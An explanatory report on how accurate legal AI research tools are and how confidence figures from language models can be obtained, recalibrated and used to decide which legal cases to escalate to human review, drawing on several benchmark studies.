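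LexisNexis complained that the researchers had never contacted it, that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that they had defined hallucination too broadly. The definition accounts for much of the disagreement. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that a linked citation leads to a real document. The answer about the imaginary Judge Wilgarten meets that standard. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, had likewise said in a podcast that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking mainly about invented cases and statutes. Dahn (2024) later proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* replacing "hallucination" with "error" or "inaccuracy", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

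All of these versions are old. The researchers finished their original evaluation in April 2024, the same month LexisNexis released a second generation of its product. According to LLRX, LexisNexis has since released Protégé and Thomson Reuters a new CoCounsel, neither of which the study covers. Yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still used the study's figures in June 2026, stating in the present tense that legal RAG systems hallucinate 17–33% of the time.

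### Tests of later products

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Each answered 200 questions about American law supplied by large law firms, though the evaluators later discarded one faulty question. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

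All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialised products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored 6 points higher on sources. The lawyers may have lost marks partly because their short answers left out points that the answer key required.

Graders gave each answer between 0 and 3 points, and an answer with small factual errors could earn 2, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right. A product could reach 80% by earning full marks on four questions in five and zero on the fifth, or by earning full marks on 40% of the questions and two points on the rest. In the second case, every answer would have been substantively correct. The score therefore can't be compared with the 65% and 42% from the earlier study, and it doesn't give the rate of right answers that a calibration test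 needs.

Some of the worst failures came on questions where the law was clear. One question asked whether a California provision lets a buyer undo a deal when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The statute is clear on this point. The lawyers understood that the question was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them mistook it for a question about real estate. Scores were also 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and only ChatGPT showed no drop.

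The largest vendors are missing from the report. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors tend to withdraw after poor results, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also discloses that at least one company it tested is its customer.

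Court decisions describe a few failures of the big publishers' newer products. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it does show that misgrounded citations, which worried the researchers in 2024, still reach courts.

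### Separating the search from the model

Companies don't let outsiders swap the parts of their products, so it is hard to tell whether an error came from the search or from the model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) studied eight research systems whose parts can be swapped. Each combined one of four language models with either BM25, a search program that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, or E5, which ranks them by embeddings. The 317 questions were in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or in French about Luxembourg's Civil Code.

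The researchers split every answer into the smallest claims that could be checked separately. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, meaning one that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support.

| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil Code, BM25 | Civil Code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
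| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

Neither search program is better throughout. GPT-5 made far fewer errors with BM25, while GPT-4 did better with E5. On the Civil Code, replacing BM25 with E5 cut Mixtral's rate by two thirds and more than doubled GPT-5's. A calibration result for a model on its own therefore can't simply be carried over to a product built on it. Somebody has to test the whole product, and test it again when the vendor changes the search. (The models are not current ones. GPT-5, the newest, came out in 2025.)

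The share of claims that are hallucinated is much lower than the share of answers that contain at least one. With BM25, GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer on the GDPR questions, and 1.5% of them were hallucinated. Mixtral with E5 averaged 6 claims, and 4.7% were hallucinated. The two systems had almost the same share of answers with a hallucinated claim, 20.1% and 21.5%, because GPT-5 made about three times as many claims. Most of these answers contained a single hallucinated claim, although GPT-5 with E5 produced one answer with eight and another with nine. A human reviewer would probably find one hallucinated claim among eighteen harder to spot than one among six.

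Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. The ordinary rate counts both contradicted and unsupported claims, so it should never be lower than the stricter one, but it sometimes is. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the Civil Code, 16.6% of answers had a contradicted claim, but only 8.3% had a claim that was contradicted or unsupported. The two rates can't have been measured against the same evidence, so the 8.3% reported for the best system is unreliable.

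A lawyer then wrote 142 new questions, and the researchers ran six of the systems on them. They conclude that the main patterns held, and the GPT systems did mostly stay ahead of Llama. But the share of affected answers for GPT-5 with BM25 on the Civil Code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%. GPT-4 with E5 now had the lowest rates, at 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the Civil Code. An agency that chose its system and cut-off using the original questions would have picked the wrong system for the new ones.

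The new set also had enough false-premise questions to draw some conclusions about them. One such question in the original set asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't require. On the lawyer's GDPR questions, all six systems had their highest rates when the premise was false, from 11.5% for GPT-4 with E5 to 53.9% for Llama with BM25. The Civil Code results were mixed, and two of the systems had their lowest rates when the premise was false.

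Harder legal questions didn't consistently produce more errors either. The original questions written in the style of a legal expert call for more interpretation than those written in the style of a citizen. On the Civil Code, Llama with BM25 hallucinated in 80% of answers to citizen-style questions and 26% of answers to expert-style questions. With the same search program, GPT-5 hallucinated less on citizen-style questions (3%) than on expert-style ones (12%). Das and colleagues suggest that experts phrase their questions more precisely, which leaves less room for unsupported additions. The wording of a question may therefore matter as much as the law behind it, at least for weaker models.

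### Warnings, refusals and missing links

None of these three studies measured calibration, because none recorded a confidence figure for each answer. The products give users some cruder signs that an answer may be unreliable.

Thomson Reuters put a notice on the home page of AI-Assisted Research saying that the tool can occasionally produce inaccuracies. The notice is the same for every question, so it doesn't help users choose which answers to check, just as a confidence score wouldn't if it were always 0.72.

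Lexis+ AI leaves some citations unlinked, which gives users a warning sign that varies from answer to answer. In *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, an article from Law360, which LexisNexis owns, the company's chief product officer explained that an unlinked citation is one the product could not validate against its own data. This helps catch invented cases, but it doesn't address whether a validated case supports the claim. He also described unlinked citations as rare, which limits how many errors they could reveal. Suppose that 2 answers in 100 contained one and that both were wrong. At the hallucination rate measured in 2024, about 17 of the 100 answers would be wrong, so escalating those two would leave about 15 wrong answers with every citation linked.

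Products can also report that they found no suitable source. In the Vals AI test, Midpage and ChatGPT each did this on 8 questions and Alexi on 2. ChatGPT often answered from its own knowledge anyway, and graders sometimes gave it partial credit. For deciding which questions to escalate, the report is more useful than the answer that follows it, because it identifies a question on which the search failed. It doesn't show whether the law is unsettled or the document is merely missing from the collection.

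## Obtaining a confidence figure from a model

None of the product tests recorded a confidence figure, so an agency that wants to escalate cases based on confidence has to obtain one itself. The several ways of doing this can give quite different numbers for the same question.

In the pay-cut claim discussed earlier, a worker in Colorado quit after her pay fell from $35 to $25 an hour, and the model must choose between (A) eligible for benefits and (B) not eligible. All the model outputs given for this claim are invented.

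### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends with "Answer: (", the operator can read the probabilities of "A" and "B". Suppose A gets 0.90, B gets 0.06, and the other 0.04 goes to tokens that are not valid answers. Dividing A's probability by the total for the two valid answers gives a confidence figure of 0.90 / 0.96 ≈ 0.94 for A.

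An evaluator could also skip the division and report 0.90. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited 15 small models and found that this choice moved the ECE up or down by an average of 0.149. Two evaluators can therefore report quite different calibration for the same model.

Token probability takes almost no compute, because the model writes a single token, but it suits only answers from a short list. In a full sentence, the probability also depends on the wording. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" get different probabilities although they mean the same thing (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*). If the model writes out its analysis before answering, the final letter mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text, so its probability will probably be close to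 1 even if the analysis was weak.

### Stated confidence

The operator can also ask the model how sure it is. If the model writes "90%", the confidence is 0.90. This method takes one short extra request and works with any model that writes text, for long answers as well as single letters.

The weakness of asking a model to state its confidence is that the figure is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

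Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token probability on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options. They took the token probability from a one-token answer, then asked the model in a follow-up request for a probability between 0 and 1. These are the results for the five models in their main analysis:

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability | Difference | Accuracy |
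|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.707 | 0.125 | 0.582 | 0.275 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.625 | 0.085 | 0.540 | 0.227 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.416 | 0.294 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.358 | 0.259 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.783 | 0.497 | 0.286 | 0.157 |

On average, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Token probability wasn't reliable either, as Gemma's 0.497 shows. All five are small models that got most of the questions wrong, so the figures can't be applied to the best current systems. On four easier test sets, stated confidence was usually close to accuracy or below it. Stated confidence was therefore least reliable when the models were least accurate and an agency would most need a warning.

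Other results are mixed. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, but almost no difference between the two in English. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence did better than token probability. It also cites broader tests that found overconfidence, large effects of prompt wording and no method that was best everywhere.

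Models sometimes give no usable confidence figure. With one wording of the prompt, fewer than 1% of Mistral-7B's replies on two of the test sets contained one. An agency would need a rule for such cases, and the safe rule is to escalate them.

Stated confidence can also be poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and relabelling the confidence values cannot correct this. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. A score computed from its token probabilities reached 0.701. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activations did better still, and the best of six reached 0.837. The model evidently contained information about which answers were wrong, but its stated confidence reflected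 little of it.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that inflate the confidence figure. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, changing nothing else. They then traced which components changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. A small group, mainly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Cutting less than 0.6% of the connections in their map of the network removed 74–79% of the preference.

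Zhao and colleagues then adjusted these components while the model was stating its confidence. On one set of trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama result is probably less impressive than it looks, because a weaker adjustment left the ECE at 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). This suggests that the stronger adjustment pushed the confidence figures for all the answers towards the same value. Only someone who runs the model on their own machines can make such adjustments.

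### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Another method is to ask the same question several times with some randomness in the model's output. If the model reasons through the pay-cut claim ten times and concludes "eligible" in eight, the sampling agreement is 0.80.

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one and still give only a rough estimate. If eight of the ten give the same answer, that answer's long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.97. If the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, repeated runs add very little, because at the standard setting each letter appears about as often as its token probability predicts.

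For free-text answers, the operator first has to decide which ones count as the same. Semantic entropy is a measure built on that step. The operator samples several answers, uses software to group them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \log_2 p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is zero, and it rises as they spread out. Groups of eight and two give 0.72, and an even split between two groups would give 1. Entropy can rank cases, but it isn't a probability, so an agency has to check it against past cases before using it to estimate the chance that an answer is right.

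Mistakes in the grouping distort the result. Suppose the software doesn't recognise that "she qualifies" and "the claimant had good cause to quit and may therefore draw benefits" mean the same. It might then split the eight matching answers into groups of five and three, and the entropy would double to 1.49. Hoche and colleagues showed that the usual comparison tools make mistakes in both directions:

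- A general-purpose tool gave an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Such a tool could easily group "eligible" with "not eligible".
- A tool trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length.

A trained replacement for the older tools compares answers on the fact the question asks about. It raised the average AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the best existing method. It also takes less compute because it processes each answer once, whereas the older tools compare every pair of answers, which means 45 comparisons for ten answers.

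Even perfect grouping can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as applying an outdated version of the Colorado rule in all ten runs. Cacioli ran 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Gemma got 36.5% of them wrong all ten times. The wrong answers may have varied on some of these questions, because Cacioli counted correct answers rather than identical ones. The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-run sampling, but it scores each question by the number of correct answers among the ten, which requires an answer key.

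Cacioli also tried to train the model to state a confidence based on those ten runs, so that users would need only one run. The planned version failed because it used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly every training example had high confidence. A later version used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774. But the model then stated almost no confidences other than 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

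### Agreement between different models

Models from different developers are less likely to share a mistake than repeated runs of one model. If three models decide the pay-cut claim and two answer "eligible", the agreement is 0.67. With three models and two outcomes, the figure can only be 0.67 or 1, so it works better as a flag for disagreement than as a probability. This method requires three requests, usually to three companies.

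Models learn from much the same text, so their mistakes overlap. *Commit or Abstain?* reports the effect of accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice of legal holding only when another model agreed. Requiring agreement cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. If the two models' mistakes had been unrelated, at most about 5% of items would have had a wrong citation. On one item, all six general-purpose models in the study picked the same wrong holding.

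### Decision models

A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of the current wave of these models, in September 2026. Jev handles yes-or-no questions, choices from a list and ratings on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*).

Jev's design is secret, but Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, describe how they built a similar model. The operator puts the file, the question and the options into one prompt, with a code letter for each option, and the network processes it in a single pass. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the network processes the file without knowing the question. The developers removed this restriction in 16 of GLiDE's 64 layers. A final layer produces a score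 $z_k$ for each option $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

If "eligible" scores 1.9 and "not eligible" scores 1.1, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31.

This is much like reading token probabilities from an ordinary model, and the main difference is in the training. GLiDE's developers trained it on both correct answers and the probabilities that other models gave to every option. One of those models reasoned at length before answering. A training example might teach GLiDE that option A is right but that option C should get a probability of 0.25.

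On a sample from a public ranking, GLiDE's ECE was 0.020 and Jev's was 0.080. GLiDE answered 81.5% of all questions correctly. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 56% of the questions, and 97.4% of those answers were correct. Its ECE varied from 0.018 on language tasks to 0.075 on questions that test knowledge, as many legal questions do. The four decision models in *Commit or Abstain?* cost between 1 and 6 cents per 1,000 questions, compared with 7 to 66 cents for the six general-purpose models.

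TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), says in the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, that Jev can't hallucinate. It can't invent a citation, because it writes no text, but it can still assign a probability of 0.95 to the wrong option. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so if the list of options leaves out the right outcome, such as asking the claimant for more facts, the model spreads all of its probability over the wrong ones. The order of the options can also change the result. Allahyar and colleagues shuffled the options during training to reduce this effect, but they don't guarantee that it is gone. The model also gives no reasons, which a claimant would need for an appeal.

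### Whether models act on their confidence

An agency might prefer to let the model decide when to decline a case. That can work only if the model's uncertainty affects whether it declines.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that language models use their confidence to decide whether to answer a question. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded their confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, more often where its confidence had been low, and was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 0.77. To test whether confidence caused the change in behavior, they altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B to resemble those behind confident or unconfident answers. It declined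 66.5% of questions at the least confident setting and 7.0% at the most confident.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from 2025 act on the confidence they state. They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. Under these rules, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, even at the highest penalties and on questions that they mostly got wrong. GPT-5-nano, for example, kept answering although its average stated confidence was 0.51.

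Wang and colleagues then applied the cut-off themselves, using each model's stated confidence. Every model's score on the hardest questions improved, but all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a system would get by declining every question. Stated confidence was still too high for the cut-off to stop enough wrong answers.

These findings are compatible, because a model can decline more often when its confidence is lower and still fail to decline more often when mistakes have worse consequences. Kumaran and colleagues got models to follow an explicit cut-off, such as declining below 70% confidence. But Gemma 3 hardly responded to the original instruction, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. They also left out a Llama model that had declined only 4% of the time. An agency would do better to apply the cut-off itself than to rely on the model to apply it.

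### Recalibration on labelled cases

To correct overconfidence, as in the hundred-case example, an agency needs past cases with a known right outcome. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides every option's score by the same constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 draws the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them apart. An engineer tries different values on the labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error. Kumaran and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with 1,000 questions and found a $T$ of 4.1, which means the raw figures were far too high. After the correction, the ECE was 0.046.

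In the pay-cut claim, the model's token probabilities give odds of 15 to 1 in favour of "eligible", which is a confidence of 0.94. With a $T$ of 4.1, the confidence falls to 0.66.

Temperature scaling can't repair a poor ranking. Suppose a model decides three such claims at 0.99, 0.94 and 0.80, and only the decision at 0.99 is wrong. The corrected figures are 0.75, 0.66 and 0.58. The wrong decision still has the highest confidence, so any cut-off that lets the system decide either of the other claims also lets the mistake through. (With more than two options, the order of cases can shift slightly, but not because the formula has any information about which answers are wrong.)

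*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a correction which strictly preserves the order of cases can't improve the trade-off between coverage and errors. It also compares temperature scaling with two other standard corrections. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the data, so all cases on one step get the same figure and the agency has fewer cut-offs to choose from. Platt scaling rescales and adds a constant, which helps with badly overconfident models. With two options, temperature scaling can move 0.94 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't produce the right figure for answers that are correct only 40% of the time.

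### What a court can get from a hosted model

Most courts would probably use a model that runs on a provider's computers, and the provider decides which figures to return.

| Method | Result for the pay-cut claim | Requests | Available from a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.94 | 1 | Only if the provider returns it |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| Sampling agreement | 0.80 | 10 | Yes |
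| Semantic entropy | 0.72 (not a probability) | 10, plus comparisons | Yes |
| Agreement between three models | 0.67 | 3 | Yes, usually from several providers |
| Decision model | 0.69 | 1 | Yes, if the provider offers one |

Access to token probabilities varies. Kumaran and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o from OpenAI, and for a DeepSeek model from another host, but only with randomness switched on. The six hosted models tested in *ZeroPoint* (2026) did not return a score for every option, so the evaluation had to use their stated confidence. A court can get every figure in the table if it runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

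A cut-off chosen for one method doesn't carry over to another. With a cut-off of 0.85, the system would decide the pay-cut claim itself if the court used uncorrected token probability or stated confidence, but would escalate it if the court used sampling agreement or a decision model. If a provider stops returning token probabilities, the court has to switch methods and use labelled cases to set a new cut-off.

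## Measuring calibration on legal questions

Researchers have rarely compared a model's confidence with its accuracy on legal questions that have a known answer. The one large comparison used models from 2023, and the two newer tests below have fewer than a hundred usable questions each. The researchers also measured confidence in different ways, so comparing calibration errors from different tests doesn't show which model is better calibrated.

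### Questions about real cases

When Dahl and colleagues asked four models about federal cases, they also measured calibration. Token probabilities were not available for three of the models, so the researchers estimated confidence from sampling agreement. They asked each question once with randomness switched off and graded that answer. They then asked it ten more times with randomness switched on and used the share of answers that matched the first as its confidence.

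The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for all question types combined, before and after the researchers rescaled the models' confidence scores to fit their observed accuracy.

| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors of the four models, but PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were better calibrated, so a court that chose GPT-4 for its accuracy would have got less reliable confidence figures.

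A model can be well calibrated and nearly always wrong. When asked for the citation of a district court case, PaLM 2 was wrong 99.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.001. Its ten repeated answers hardly ever matched its first, so its confidence was close to zero, and any sensible cut-off would have sent these answers to a human. By contrast, Llama 2, with three worked examples in the prompt, was wrong every time it was asked whether a Supreme Court case existed and almost never changed its answer, for an ECE of 0.998.

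GPT-4's results by question type, also with three examples in the prompt, were as follows:

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 0.149 | 0.073 | 0.024 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.145 |
| What is its citation? | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 0.454 | 0.357 | 0.320 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 0.239 | 0.165 | – |
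| In what year was it overruled? | 0.377 | – | – |
| Do these two cases agree? | 0.319 | – | – |

Dahl and colleagues concluded that calibration is worse on complex questions and on lower-court cases. The first conclusion holds only roughly, because GPT-4 was worst calibrated when asked who wrote an opinion, which they class as an easy question. They suggest that models name famous judges too often.

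The conclusion about lower courts fits only one row of GPT-4's results, the question of which court decided the case. In every other row that allows a comparison, GPT-4's ECE was lower for the lower courts. The prompt for this question included the case's citation, which identified the Supreme Court because only its cases appear in the *U.S. Reports*. The 13 courts of appeals share one series of reports and the 94 district courts share another, so their citations didn't identify the specific court.

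GPT-4 was less accurate on lower-court cases, naming the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court cases, 96% of appeals cases and 92% of district court cases. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), which gives about 0.65 for the Supreme Court and 0.40 for the other two. Its confidence therefore fell by more than its accuracy on the more obscure lower-court cases, in response to missing knowledge.

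Judging whether two precedents agree is closer to answering a real legal question. GPT-4 got 45% of these judgments wrong, and the same calculation puts its average confidence at about 0.87. But the study excluded pairs of cases whose relationship was ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how confident the model is when lawyers would disagree. The study also had no answer key for central holdings, so it couldn't measure calibration on them.

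PaLM 2 must have been underconfident on at least one type of easy question, although Dahl and colleagues say the models' calibration errors always ran towards overconfidence. Without examples in the prompt, PaLM 2 correctly confirmed the existence of 98.4% of district court cases, but its ECE was 0.183. Overconfidence could have produced an ECE of at most 0.016, because confidence can't exceed 1. When evaluators pool question types, underconfidence on easy questions can offset overconfidence on hard ones in the same bin, so PaLM 2's pooled ECE of 0.057 may make it look better calibrated than it was.

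Rescaling brought all four pooled figures to about 0.05 or below. It pushed all of Llama 2's confidence scores below 0.3, which roughly matched the model's low accuracy, but no answer would have passed a cut-off a court could accept. The other three models still had noticeable errors at confidence levels between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Logic questions from a law school entrance test

A preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, included questions from the analytical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one question, six of eight students must give talks over three days. George can speak only on Tuesday, neither Olivia nor Robert can speak in the afternoon, and a further rule applies if Nina speaks. The candidate must find the schedule that follows all the rules. These questions test logic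 and require no knowledge of law. They show how confident a model is when it applies rules it has been given, which is only part of an adjudicator's work.

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to reason in at most 100 words and then give a probability for each of the five options. They took the probability of the model's favoured option as its confidence. The set had 230 questions, but they kept only the 86 for which every model gave a usable reply. If models tended to give unusable replies to the hardest questions, the remaining 86 are easier than the full set.

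| Model | Type | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 96.5% | 98.0% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 96.5% | 97.5% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 95.3% | 99.7% | 0.05 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 96.5% | 81.5% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 34.9% | 63.8% | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 45.3% | 71.4% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 41.9% | 80.9% | 0.39 |
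| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 29.1% | 67.4% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 36.0% | 85.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 38.4% | 89.5% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 33.7% | 88.8% | 0.57 |

The reasoning models averaged 75% accuracy, 86% confidence and an ECE of 0.19. The chat models averaged 45%, 82% and 0.40. But hardly any model was close to these averages. Four models, including one that the researchers class as a chat model, solved nearly all the puzzles, and seven got more than half wrong. Perhaps the four worked through the puzzles in hidden reasoning before writing their 100 words, while the others could reason only within those 100 words.

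Mean confidence differed much less between the groups than accuracy did. The seven weak models were right 37% of the time on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. o3 was right 83 times out of 86, with a mean confidence of 82%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a mean confidence of 81% but solved fewer than half of the puzzles. An agency that saw only the two models' confidence figures could not tell that o3 was far more accurate.

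Michael and colleagues did not grade the LSAT questions by difficulty, so the study doesn't show whether confidence fell on the harder ones. Their other tests provide some indirect evidence. GPT-4o answered 97% of a set of science questions correctly with a mean confidence of 92%. On the LSAT questions, its accuracy was 61 points lower, but its confidence was only 6 points lower. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

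To vary only difficulty, the researchers had the models predict the age at which a person would die. When the guess had to fall within 20 years of the truth, mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance of success was 92.0%. When it had to fall within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%. Confidence fell on the harder task, but by much less than the chance of success. Predicting lifespans has little in common with reading statutes, and the wording of these questions makes their difficulty obvious, which is seldom true of legal questions.

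### Confident errors about Indian contract law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) uses 60 scenarios that the researchers wrote, 50 on established contract law and ten on specific relief. Most of those ten are about a 2018 amendment to India's Specific Relief Act. The amendment made specific performance, a court order requiring someone who breaks a contract to do what they promised, the default, with some exceptions. Before then, judges had discretion over whether to order it.

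The paper tested three consumer systems in early 2026: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, the free version of Perplexity (which searches the web), and Meta AI in WhatsApp. Each system had to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The paper does not report the 95% intervals in the table.

| System | Right, all 60 | Right, last ten | 95% interval for the ten | Mean confidence | Wrong at 9 or above, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
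| ChatGPT | 88.3% | 70% | 40–89% | 9.4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 76.7% | 60% | 31–83% | 8.8 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 68.3% | 50% | 24–76% | 9.1 | 31.7% |

John and colleagues describe a steep drop in accuracy on the recent specific relief statute. They suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the few new ones, though they concede that their test can't establish the cause. The drop itself is uncertain because they asked only ten questions about the statute. On the previous ten questions, which covered damages and contract terms, the systems scored 80%, 70% and 60%, and each got only one more question wrong on specific relief.

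In one scenario, a seller broke a contract, and the buyer hired somebody else to complete the deal and sued the seller for the cost. The amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice first. Perplexity invented a seven-day period, even though it can look up the statute online.

The last column of the table shows what John and colleagues call the high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases in which a system was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10. They note that this rate doesn't measure calibration. Measuring calibration also requires the number of right answers at that confidence. If a system answers 60 cases, all with a confidence of 9 out of 10, and gets 54 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its high-confidence error rate is 10%. A system that always states 8 has a rate of zero, even if all its answers are wrong.

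The rate is still useful for deciding which cases to escalate to a human. If a court let the system decide every case in which its confidence was 9 or above, the rate would be the share of all cases decided wrongly without human review. Meta AI made 19 errors, all with a confidence of 9 or above, so this cut-off would have sent none of them to a human. It would have sent three of ChatGPT's seven errors and five of Perplexity's 14. The paper doesn't report how many correct answers it would also have sent.

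The averages allow a rough estimate of calibration if 9.1 out of 10 means a 91% chance of being right and the averages cover all 60 scenarios. The ECE cannbe smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so it was at least 0.23 for Meta AI, 0.11 for Perplexity and 0.06 for ChatGPT. Only Meta AI's difference is clearly larger than chance could produce in 60 questions.

The prompt probably raised the confidence figures, because it instructed each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court and to give "a definitive verdict". John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the systems to sound certain.

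This matters most for the one scenario about unsettled law, on whether the 2018 amendment applies to contracts made before it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that it did not, in *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects*, but in late 2024 the court recalled that judgment, which left the point open. To pass, a system had to recognise this, even though the prompt required a definitive verdict. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave its confidence as 10 out of 10. The researchers don't describe the other two answers. It is hard to say how much of Meta AI's confidence came from not knowing about the recall and how much from the instruction. A fairer test would ask for a verdict and, separately, whether the law is settled.

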